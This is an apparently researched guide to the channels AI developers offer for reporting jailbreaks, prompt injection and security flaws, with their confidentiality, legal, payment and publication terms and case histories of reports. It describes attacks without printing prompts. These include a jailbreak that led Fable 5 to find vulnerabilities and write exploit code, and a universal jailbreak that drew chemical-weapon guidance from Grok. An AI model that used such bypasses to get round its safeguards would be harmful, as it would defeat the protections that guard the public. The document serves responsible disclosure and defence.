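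These rules don't specify where to report prompt injection. If hidden text makes Claude Code run a command without permission, the security bounty is the obvious channel, because the permission request is part of the code. It's less clear where to report hidden text that gets Claude to reveal something in a reply, since Anthropic excludes problems with "model content and responses" from the bounty. In that case, a reporter could submit a security report describing what the attacker gains and mention that the issue may belong to the safety team.

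The quickest way to find the bounty's current submission form is through the link in Anthropic's security.txt file. An Anthropic help page from March 2026 still linked to a different HackerOne form, which Longpre and colleagues had surveyed in July 2025 as the company's vulnerability disclosure form. That older form probably belonged to the programme that has since closed. It allowed anonymous reports, so a reporter who needs anonymity should check that the new form does too.

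Reports to Anthropic come under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which excludes systems that belong to third parties, even under an Anthropic web address. This policy can be confused with Anthropic's policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other organisations' software and sets targets of 30 and 45 days for publishing details. If another company made a mistake when building Claude into its product, the report should go to that company. If the same flaw affects several AI services, Anthropic asks for a separate report to each.

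### Anthropic's channels for jailbreaks

Anthropic has published two email addresses for reporting jailbreaks and similar safety problems. Its Responsible Disclosure Policy, last updated in February 2025, lists usersafety@anthropic.com, while its security bounty rules, dated 7 May 2026, list modelbugbounty@anthropic.com. Someone who starts from the security.txt file could end up with either address, because the file's policy link leads to the first and its contact link leads to the form for the programme that uses the second.

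This discrepancy is older than the public bounty. When Anthropic announced an expansion of its model safety bounty in 2024, it asked for safety reports at usersafety@. The disclosure programme that closed in May had nearly the same text as the policy on Anthropic's website, including the sentence welcoming reports of jailbreaks, but gave modelbugbounty@ instead of usersafety@.

Anthropic lists usersafety@ for jailbreaks on its Transparency Hub, an overview of its safety practices. It updated the page on 23 July 2026, eleven weeks after the bounty rules, so usersafety@ is more likely to be the current address. But there is no sign that modelbugbounty@ has closed, and anyone who comes through HackerOne will still find it. It makes sense to send a single email to both addresses and ask for confirmation. The promise to acknowledge reports within three business days may not apply to these emails,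 because the policies that contain it exclude jailbreaks.

There are separate channels for biological jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for submitting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. The page mentions no application or confidentiality agreement, and it dates from March, almost five months before Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that people outside the bounties had nowhere to go. Their claim is too strong for biological jailbreaks of Claude. Their complaint about what happens after submission is better supported, since Anthropic doesn't say on the page how it will judge a report or when it will reply.

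Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is the paid and private counterpart. People apply through a form, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. Those it accepts receive an invitation on HackerOne and sign a confidentiality agreement. Participants try to get past the Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard Claude against dangerous requests. To qualify, a jailbreak has to extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic shares only with participants. They get free access to a copy of the set-up that protects Anthropic's most advanced model, and they can submit jailbreaks at any time. One of the programme's stated aims is to give people "one central legitimate channel" for reporting publicly available jailbreaks, though Anthropic now has five channels for jailbreaks, including both email addresses.

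The newest channel is for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It followed a dispute over Claude Fable 5. By Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, the US government took the model offline days after its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reported at the start of July that Anthropic would open a HackerOne programme for such jailbreaks, and the programme is now open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anybody can submit without a confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. The programme names only Fable 5, so a cyber jailbreak of another Claude model should go to Anthropic's email addresses. Fable 5 findings should go through HackerOne rather than to cyber-safeguards@anthropic.com, which is for comments on the safeguards and on how Anthropic grades jailbreaks.

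Anthropic has published a draft of its grading system, which lets reporters estimate how seriously it will take a finding. The system has four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different tasks or targets the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
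- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic can raise the level, for instance if it cannot fix the problem quickly, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is informational, however many tasks the technique works on.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores zero, because every scanner detects it. A good report therefore compares the model's output with what existing tools can do, so that the triager doesn't have to work it out. Reporters can also avoid unnecessary work by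 checking what the classifiers are meant to stop. They aren't meant to stop fraud without malware, or techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt (its standing instructions), which Anthropic publishes anyway.

Anthropic has an open programme for cyber jailbreaks and a closed one for biological jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had intervened over Fable 5's cyber capabilities. The timing supports their explanation. Anthropic may also have a practical reason to keep the biological programme closed, because the bounty depends on a secret list of dangerous questions. But protecting the list doesn't explain why participants need permission to discuss jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

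### Google

Google's main channel for outside researchers is its reward programme for flaws in AI products, the AI VRP. Longpre and colleagues describe it as covering attacks on privacy and security, along with some flaws specific to AI, such as prompt injection and the extraction of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts all but content violations, which it sends to other channels.

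A jailbreak that produces harmful text is usually a content violation, so the reporter has to use the feedback tools inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but gets no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. Users can also fill in a separate legal complaint form to explain why the content is unlawful in their country, but Google warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools let users flag a particular reply, but neither has a place to describe the method that produced it. For a universal jailbreak, the method is the important part because it will produce many other replies.

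Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme on the grounds that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. They dispute this, and point to methods that let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right, that is mainly a reason not to treat a jailbreak as an ordinary bug with a bounty and a patch. OpenAI makes a similar argument about its security bounty but still gives reporters a separate form. A developer that expects a fix to take months has at least as much reason to want early, detailed reports, and an inbox would be enough to receive them.

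For now, someone with a serious jailbreak of a Google model has no good public way to report it. If the same technique also hijacks an agent or exposes another user's data, the reporter should describe that effect first, since it may bring the report within the AI VRP's scope. If the jailbreak only produces harmful text, the official route is the in-product tools, and the reporter should keep a record of the date and the conversation because Google won't confirm that it received the report.

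### SpaceXAI, Meta and Microsoft

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, develops the Grok models. Its bounty programme covers security flaws, but the rules quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave exclude "model issues" and direct them to safety@x.ai, so all reports about the model's behaviour go to that inbox. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for jailbreaks. They evidently don't count the inbox, where Barton-Cooper's 2025 report received only an automated reply.

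Meta's vulnerability disclosure programme also excludes jailbreaks and problems with model content, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who mention no other address for reporting them. They say the programmes at Google, SpaceXAI and Meta concentrate on conventional problems such as stolen company data, access to other people's accounts and faulty logins. Someone who finds a flaw of that kind in a Meta AI product can report it through the company's ordinary security route.

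Microsoft has a bounty programme for AI, which Longpre and colleagues mention without describing its scope. It is also one of the companies working with Anthropic on the grading system for cyber jailbreaks. Its involvement doesn't mean Microsoft accepts reports of jailbreaks in its own products, so a reporter should read the programme's current scope before sending one.

### Researcher access, invited testing and policy contacts

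Developers' policy programmes can also look like reporting channels. Anthropic's illustrate the main types.

Researcher access programmes help people carry out studies. Anthropic, for example, gives some researchers free use of Claude, and the staff who run such a scheme decide who receives it. Security professionals whose legitimate work Claude keeps refusing can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which permits uses of certain models that the safeguards would otherwise block. Someone who has found a way to stop Claude refusing has a jailbreak to report, and an application for access won't get that report to the people who can fix it.

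In invited testing, the developer chooses the testers and the subject. Anthropic's safeguards team works with outside experts to test topics from its usage policy, which it calls policy vulnerability testing. Anthropic has also had models evaluated by the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. FAR.AI does similar work for several developers. These testers already have a contact and an agreed way to deliver results, so they have a good channel for reporting problems within the agreed subject. An outsider with an urgent finding would first have to be accepted as a tester, which can be slow. When Anthropic expanded its model safety bounty in 2024, applications closed on 16 August and applicants were told to expect an answer in the autumn. Anthropic asked anyone who had already found a problem to email usersafety@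 in the meantime.

The same advice applies to the bounties that now accept applications all year. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how long admission takes, but a person with a working jailbreak can send a short report through an open channel on the day they apply. Someone who cares about the reward may want to ask first whether an early report would affect it, but a report of something dangerous shouldn't wait for an answer.

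Anthropic's policy contacts are disclosure@anthropic.com, for questions about its Responsible Disclosure Policy, and bugbounty@anthropic.com, for questions about the bounty. People can use either address to ask whether a planned test is allowed, and Anthropic asks anyone who is unsure to email disclosure@anthropic.com before going ahead. Staff who answer these questions may well forward a misdirected report, but Anthropic doesn't promise that.

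Anthropic also says on its Transparency Hub that it keeps open channels with the research community for "informal reporting of potential issues or concerns", but it gives no address, scope or response time for them. Researchers who already know someone at the company will find this reassuring, but others won't learn from it where to send a report.

Developers also exchange information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2026 the forum announced plans to share information with a wider range of outside parties. Until it does, an individual can't rely on the forum to pass a finding from one company to another.

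### Which channel takes which finding

The table shows where to report six kinds of finding to six developers. "Not checked" means a channel may exist, and the reporter should look at the developer's own site. The last row gives the date of the evidence for each column.

| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXAI | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | Security Bug Bounty | Security bounty, through the form in security.txt | AI VRP | Bounty programme | Ordinary security route, details not checked | AI bounty, scope not checked |
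| Agent hijacked by hidden text | Safety Bug Bounty | Security bounty if it defeats a control in the code, otherwise unclear | AI VRP | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Universal jailbreak, biological | Bio Bounty Program by application, or the model-behaviour form | Public form, or model safety bounty by application | In-product feedback | safety@x.ai | Outside the disclosure programme, other routes not checked | Not checked |
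| Jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks | Model-behaviour form | HackerOne programme for Fable 5, both email addresses for other models | In-product feedback | safety@x.ai | Outside the disclosure programme, other routes not checked | Not checked |
| Any other jailbreak | Model-behaviour form | usersafety@ and modelbugbounty@ | In-product feedback | safety@x.ai | Outside the disclosure programme, other routes not checked | Not checked |
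| Harmful reply with no attacker | Content form | usersafety@ | In-product feedback | safety@x.ai | Not checked | Not checked |
| Date of evidence | OpenAI's pages, January to July 2026 | Anthropic's pages, March to July 2026 | Longpre and colleagues, January 2026; Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 | Longpre and colleagues, citing a page from 2023 |

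The evidence is strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic, which describe most of these channels on their own pages. The columns for SpaceXAI and Meta are based on an account by two critics. What a program covers can change within weeks, as it did when OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program stopped covering GPT-5.5, so a reporter should check the developer's current page before sending anything.

For a developer that isn't in the table, including the Chinese companies and the smaller publishers of open models, a reporter can first look for a security.txt file. If there is none, FLARE-AI can send one report to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. But it uses the developers' official email addresses and reporting systems, so a jailbreak report may still reach a team whose rules exclude jailbreaks.

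## What a reporter agrees to: confidentiality, legal protection, payment and publication

Every channel has terms that determine who else a reporter may tell about a finding, whether the company could take action against the reporter, what it pays, and when the reporter may publish. A reporter should read these terms before sending a finding, because a confidentiality clause is hard to get out of afterwards. The table compares five programmes on everything except legal protection, which needs a longer explanation.

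| Programme | May the finder tell other vendors? | When may the finder publish? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Unclear | Only with OpenAI's consent | Paid |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty (biology) | Unclear, so ask first | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 | Yes | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | None |
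| OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty | Not before OpenAI authorises it | After authorisation, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days | Up to $100,000 |
| Anthropic's security bounty | Yes, about similar flaws in their own services | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Paid |

### Confidentiality

Anyone who joins OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic lets participants reveal only that the programme exists and that they take part. Without permission, they may not disclose any jailbreaks (even those Anthropic has fixed), the test questions, classifier details, the models under test or the names of other participants. OpenAI's wording, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, is at least as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

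Because the confidentiality terms cover "communications", a participant who thinks OpenAI graded a jailbreak too low, or took too long to fix it, probably can't publish the emails to prove it. The obligations can also be one-sided. Anthropic may use, store, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely, for its safety research and model development.

Developers have a good reason for some secrecy. Anyone who sees a working jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it, and a biology jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this reason. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which gives the highest discoverability score to a technique that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

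That argument supports a temporary embargo, though, and these agreements have no published end date. A developer could defend longer secrecy by saying that a fixed jailbreak may still work on other companies' models, or that a small change may revive it. But if other models are still vulnerable, their developers need to know, and the agreements seem to prevent the finder from telling them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the NDAs protect the developers' reputations more than they protect the public.

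The terms may also put good testers off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it. They also cite a commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty but thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". Nobody knows how many capable people have stayed away for this reason.

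### The cyber programme and the suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much looser terms and requires no NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they are explicitly allowed to report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the episode that led to the programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt it that bypassed its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended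 access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and the model returned the next day.

Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was serious. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

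A leading model went offline because of a single outside report, before the developer and the government had any shared standard for judging how bad the finding was. In the post announcing the model's return, Anthropic also announced the new reporting programme and a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that this pressure explains why only the cyber channel is open, but there is another possible explanation. Anthropic argues that publishing software vulnerabilities generally helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Biology has no comparable patch, so a company might reasonably want a longer embargo there. But a longer embargo would still allow the finder to warn another developer privately.

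Anthropic has promised to notify the appropriate government counterparts quickly about significant jailbreaks, so officials may see a serious finding submitted through the open programme.

### Legal protection

A safe harbour treats good-faith testing as authorised, which matters because anti-hacking laws generally depend on whether someone had permission to access a system. GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers a fairly full version. It promises not to sue, press for prosecution or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It treats research under the policy as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and waives any copyright claims over bypassing its technical protections. It also gives researchers a limited exemption from its site policies.

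Anthropic's version is narrower. The company promises not to take legal action over research and disclosure that follow its policy, if it decides that the researcher made a good-faith effort. It generally presumes good faith when the researcher keeps to the usual limits on testing, obeys the law, doesn't demand payment as a condition of disclosure, and isn't on a sanctions list or living in a country under US sanctions.

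The presumption is useful, but Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone acted in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* warns that this kind of clause, which it also found at Meta, could deter honest researchers. HackerOne advises companies not to decide this alone. It recommends that the two sides try to agree, and turn to established practice if they can't. It also says a company should not withdraw a safe harbour retroactively.

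Anthropic's safe harbour may not cover jailbreak testers at all. It applies to research "in accordance with this Policy", and the policy excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models. Yet in the same policy Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports by email and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. A tester could argue that this invitation implies permission to test, and Anthropic could answer that it explicitly excluded such testing. Anthropic may never want to dispute this with someone who reported a jailbreak responsibly, but the tester has no written promise to rely on.

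A reporter risks losing their account as well as being sued. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and a developer can close an account for that. Anthropic's safe harbour rules out legal action but does not mention account suspension. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes companies suspending researchers who reported flaws, and finds that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, though that assessment predates the 2026 programmes. In return for signing the NDA, members of Anthropic's private bounty get clearer permission to test, with a separate copy of the model for authorised red-teaming.

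OpenAI offers better written protection for jailbreak research. Its security bounty rules exclude jailbreak submissions but extend its safe harbour to research on "model issues" that follows the policy. OpenAI also says the policy overrides any agreement that conflicts with it, which should help a tester whose research breaks the ordinary usage rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that OpenAI widened its safe harbour in response to an early draft of the institute's proposal, but the institute still finds the exact scope ambiguous.

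The US Department of Justice also offers some reassurance, mostly for conventional security work. In 2022 it said it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

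To fill this gap, HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it makes three commitments, set out in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*:

- It exempts good-faith AI research from terms of service and usage policies that would interfere with it, on a limited basis.
- It does not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections.
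- If someone else sues, it takes steps to make known that the research was in good faith, when the researcher asks.

The definition of research includes testing for any "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to cover jailbreaks. It excludes people who withhold findings until someone pays them. It also applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so permission to test one developer's model does not extend to another's.

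HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could protect jailbreak research and still refuse jailbreak reports. HackerOne's record for Anthropic's closed disclosure programme, dated 7 May 2026, shows the older safe harbour as adopted and leaves the AI field empty. Both fields are empty in the security bounty's record from the same day. An empty field doesn't prove that Anthropic has declined, and a tester can check for the safe harbour badge on the current programme page. OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, so HackerOne's framework doesn't automatically apply to them.

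A tester who is unsure whether a planned test is allowed should describe it to the company and get a written answer before starting. They should also save a dated copy of the policy, because Anthropic can change its rules at any time but applies the version in force when it received the report.

### Payment

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500 for high-severity problems, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's launch post for the programme doesn't state any amounts. The $100,000 maximum sometimes given for it belongs to OpenAI's other programme, the Security Bug Bounty. OpenAI announced the increase to $100,000 in *Security on the path to AGI*, a year before the Safety Bug Bounty existed. The previous maximum was $20,000, as eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) confirms.

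Few people will earn anything close to the maximum. Days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, the technology news site DIGIT found on Bugcrowd that OpenAI had paid an average of $500 for two reports. Two reports are too few to predict later payments, but the security programme had a longer record, with 417 bugs rewarded in total and an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months, less than 1% of the maximum.

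Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak in its private biological bounty. The maximum was $15,000 in August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), and $25,000 in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Each reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's harmful answers are. Anthropic judges this with an internal rubric, so a participant can't work out the likely reward in advance.

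Anthropic's security bounty has rules that can reduce or eliminate a reward. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and only if it can reproduce the flaw from that report. It makes one payment when several vulnerabilities have the same cause. A reporter may get $100 if the report only leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation, or if it leads another company to make a fix that Anthropic coordinates.

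Developers generally don't pay for jailbreaks reported through open channels. The cyber programme for Fable 5 is unpaid, and OpenAI's security bounty offers no rewards for jailbreaks, though OpenAI may reward academic research on model safety in "very limited cases" if the researcher sends the paper to disclosure@openai.com.

Paying reporters more could improve public safety. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market if no legitimate channel pays well. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously, since it hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. But someone with a serious jailbreak of a Claude model may currently have to choose between a paid programme that requires silence and an open channel that pays nothing.

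A reporter can ask what a finding is worth, but should never make disclosure conditional on payment. OpenAI and Anthropic deny safe harbour to anyone who uses threats or extortion, and a badly worded question about money can look like a threat. It is safer to send the report first and ask about the reward separately.

### Publication

Outside the biological bounties, both companies accept that researchers will eventually publish. In its security bounty, OpenAI asks reporters to keep the details confidential until its security team authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. A reporter who has heard nothing after 90 days doesn't automatically have permission to publish.

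Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish security vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to tell any third party that a vulnerability exists until it confirms in writing, and it sets no deadline for that confirmation. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software, its policy sets publication deadlines, which it may extend if a patch is unusually complex to deploy. It could offer outside reporters similar deadlines for ordinary security bugs, since its own are no harder to fix than other organisations'.

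Anthropic's security rules also let researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. To follow both rules, a researcher can tell another company about the flaw in its product without mentioning that Anthropic has it too.

HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* warns that a programme's own terms on confidentiality and disclosure may take precedence over the platform's guidelines. A reporter who has published findings from other HackerOne programmes may therefore not be allowed to do so with the next one.

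### One jailbreak, three vendors

Suppose a biologist has joined Anthropic's model safety bounty and signed the NDA. She finds a universal jailbreak, submits it, and then realises that the same prompt works on models from OpenAI and Google. She wants to warn both companies. This is how the published terms apply to what she might tell them:

| What she wants to tell OpenAI and Google | May she? |
|---|---|
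| She takes part in Anthropic's bounty | Yes |
| Anthropic's model has a universal jailbreak | Not without Anthropic's consent |
| This prompt works on your model | Unclear, so she should get consent first |
| How the prompt performed on Anthropic's test questions | Not without Anthropic's consent |

The third row matters most, because the other two companies need the prompt to fix their models. She could argue that a flaw in OpenAI's model is OpenAI's business and that reporting it discloses nothing about Anthropic. She could also point to Anthropic's general disclosure policy, in which the company encourages separate reports to every affected company and promises never to restrict them. But that policy excludes jailbreaks, such as the prompt she submitted, and the bounty's terms bar participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks" outside the programme without express consent. Barton-Cooper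 and Gleave consider the position legally ambiguous, and the answer depends on the agreement she signed, which may be more detailed than the public summary.

She should therefore ask Anthropic for written permission immediately. A narrow request is easier to approve, so she could ask to send the safety teams at OpenAI and Google only the prompt, without the test questions, any details of the classifiers, or any mention of Claude. If Anthropic would rather contact them itself, it has already reserved the right to share what she submitted and can do so through the Frontier Model Forum. She should then ask for confirmation that the warning reached both companies, because the published terms don't oblige Anthropic to send it. If Anthropic refuses permission, she needs legal advice before telling anyone else.

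This would have been much easier to deal with before signing. If she had found the jailbreak before she signed, she could have reported it to all three companies on the same day, through Anthropic's public form for biological jailbreaks, OpenAI's model-behaviour form and Google's in-product tools. She might have lost the chance at a $35,000 reward, since Anthropic pays only for new jailbreaks, but no bounty NDA would have stopped her from warning the others.

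If the same thing happened with a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, she could report it to Anthropic's open programme and tell OpenAI and Google straight away. She would only have to agree with Anthropic on when to publish.

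## How official channels have handled reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to acknowledge a security report within three business days. Outsiders can't easily tell how often they do, because the public evidence is a handful of cases, most described only by the person who made the report. In one case, a developer answered within hours. In others, the reporter waited weeks for a reply from a human or never got one.

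### Two security reports to OpenAI

On 10 December 2024, the security firm Tenable emailed OpenAI to ask for a security contact. According to Tenable's published timeline (2025), OpenAI asked for the report, received it and acknowledged it the same day. But Tenable had to ask for an update a week later, and its advisory lists no fix.

A month later Benjamin Flesch, a German security researcher, could not get any answer. He had noticed that anyone could make ChatGPT's crawler, the program that fetches web pages for the chatbot, flood a website of their choice with requests and possibly overwhelm it. Writing on a forum as bflesch, he said he spotted the flaw in ten minutes and then spent a week trying to reach a human. AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) preserves the advisory he had published by 10 January. The table combines the advisory's list of the routes he tried with details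 from his forum posts.

| Where Flesch reported the flaw | What came back, by his account |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd | Nothing from OpenAI. Bugcrowd's staff asked for videos and screenshots, would not run his test command and refused to forward the report |
| disclosure@openai.com, the address in OpenAI's security.txt file | A reply that the mailbox was no longer in use and that he should go to Bugcrowd |
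| OpenAI's code repositories on GitHub | Nothing |
| OpenAI's two privacy addresses | An AI-written reply with a link to general help pages |
| OpenAI's customer support | An AI-written reply with a link to general help pages |
| Microsoft's security addresses (its servers sent the traffic) | Nothing |
| Microsoft's online form for attacks | A notice, half an hour after the acknowledgement, that the case was closed |
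| Cloudflare's programme on HackerOne (Cloudflare runs the gateway to ChatGPT) | HackerOne's staff closed the report as "informative" and refused to forward it |

According to Flesch, after news outlets and forum users picked up the advisory, OpenAI disabled the vulnerable function without contacting him. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* cites him as the source for both the fix and the earlier silence. Its reporter asked OpenAI and Microsoft for comment, but the article contains no answer from either. The order of events suggests that publicity prompted the fix, although OpenAI could already have been working on one.

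Flesch reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, as OpenAI's bounty rules told reporters to do for anything related to vulnerabilities. The rules also promised a prompt initial response. If his account is right, the report failed at the first check, which people outside OpenAI carried out. In the reviewers' defence, the flaw exposed none of OpenAI's data, and bounties often reject reports about overloading a service. Anthropic, for example, excludes denial-of-service attacks from rewards. Flesch has also received many worthless reports himself, and says he sympathises with people who have to sort them. But OpenAI's own servers would have carried out this attack, so it was up to OpenAI to stop it.

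It isn't clear why Tenable got through and Flesch didn't. An established security firm may get more attention than an individual. OpenAI may also have retired a mailbox between December and January, or Tenable may just have been lucky.

### Two suspected leaks from ChatGPT and its API

In May 2025 another researcher thought OpenAI was leaking its customers' conversations. They had sent long recordings to OpenAI's transcription service, which turns speech into text, and received fluent replies in several languages that had nothing to do with the audio. One reply was a detailed financial report on a little-known company in Kazakhstan. The researcher later published this timeline:

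- 29 May: the researcher sends an encrypted report to OpenAI's disclosure mailbox and receives an automated acknowledgement.
- 10 June: the researcher sends a follow-up and hears nothing from a human.
- 15 July: after 47 days, the researcher publishes a warning that describes the suspected leak but leaves out how to reproduce it.
- 16 July: OpenAI's security team replies that there was no leak, and explains what happened.

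The cause was a bug in how the service handled recordings close to its limit of 1,500 seconds. The service splits audio into tokens, the small units that a model processes. If a recording produced too many tokens, the software discarded the entire input and sent the model an empty request. The model then generated a random first token and continued from there, producing a plausible answer that was not based on any input. When the researcher checked the financial report again, most of the figures were suspiciously round and did not match public filings. The researcher accepted OpenAI's explanation and apologised for calling the bug a leak.

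This is the only one of these cases in which both sides have explained themselves in public. The researcher says OpenAI confirmed that a fix was already live, but a member of OpenAI's security staff wrote in a public discussion that the company was still working on one. The same employee acknowledged that OpenAI had taken a while to respond.

The researcher had avoided Bugcrowd because its terms appeared to forbid publication even after a fix. In the public discussion, OpenAI's staff said they were happy for researchers to publish once the company had dealt with a problem. Some of the delay may have come from the researcher's choice of channel, though Flesch's experience gives little reason to think Bugcrowd would have been faster. The disclosure mailbox had acknowledged the report, so the researcher could reasonably expect somebody to read it. Two or three sentences from OpenAI in June would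 probably have prevented a public scare about private conversations.

A similar report had a very different outcome. Uzonyi (2026), in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, describes using ChatGPT for an ordinary task and receiving what looked like another person's medical information. He reconstructed the sequence from Bugcrowd's activity log. He gives no dates, so the account shows what happened in what order but not how long anything took:

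1. Uzonyi reports the exposure. A reviewer closes the report as "Not reproducible" and asks for proof of impact.
2. He files a related report, insisting that the data is real. Reviewers mark it as a duplicate.
3. He files another report with "URGENT" in the title.
4. Reviewers reopen the closed report. They tell him that a broader internal review has validated a technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions".
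5. OpenAI fixes the issue, and the report receives Bugcrowd's critical rating, P1, and a $2,000 reward.

Bugcrowd's public entry for the report shows the rating, the reward and the status "Resolved", so these facts don't depend on Uzonyi's word. What ChatGPT exposed is less certain. Uzonyi writes in his abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data belonged to another user, but the document also contains a statement that OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the data included personal or health information. OpenAI evidently accepted that the flaw was real and took it seriously, but it has not publicly confirmed that ChatGPT exposed another user's data.

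A user cannot reliably tell an invented reply from a leaked one. Both can be detailed and coherent, and repeating the prompt may reproduce neither. The company can check its own records, so Uzonyi recommends that a reviewer with access to the logs see any such report before anyone closes it as impossible to reproduce. The transcription case supports his recommendation, since checking the request would have shown that the model had received no input. These checks take staff time, and most alarming replies will turn out to be invented. But a triager who relies on reproduction alone can close a report of a real flaw, as happened with Uzonyi's report.

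### Jailbreak reports

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to safety@x.ai. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. In an account published on 3 August 2026, at least nine months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave said he had received only an automated response.

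Barton-Cooper had used the correct address, which xAI, now SpaceXAI, listed for jailbreaks and prompt injection in a security.txt file valid until June 2026. SpaceXAI may have read the report and fixed the problem without telling him. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether the jailbreak still works. They suspect that fear of liability may be one reason developers stay silent. From the automated response, Barton-Cooper couldn't tell whether anyone had seen the evidence of a chemical-weapons risk or whether he needed to raise it elsewhere.

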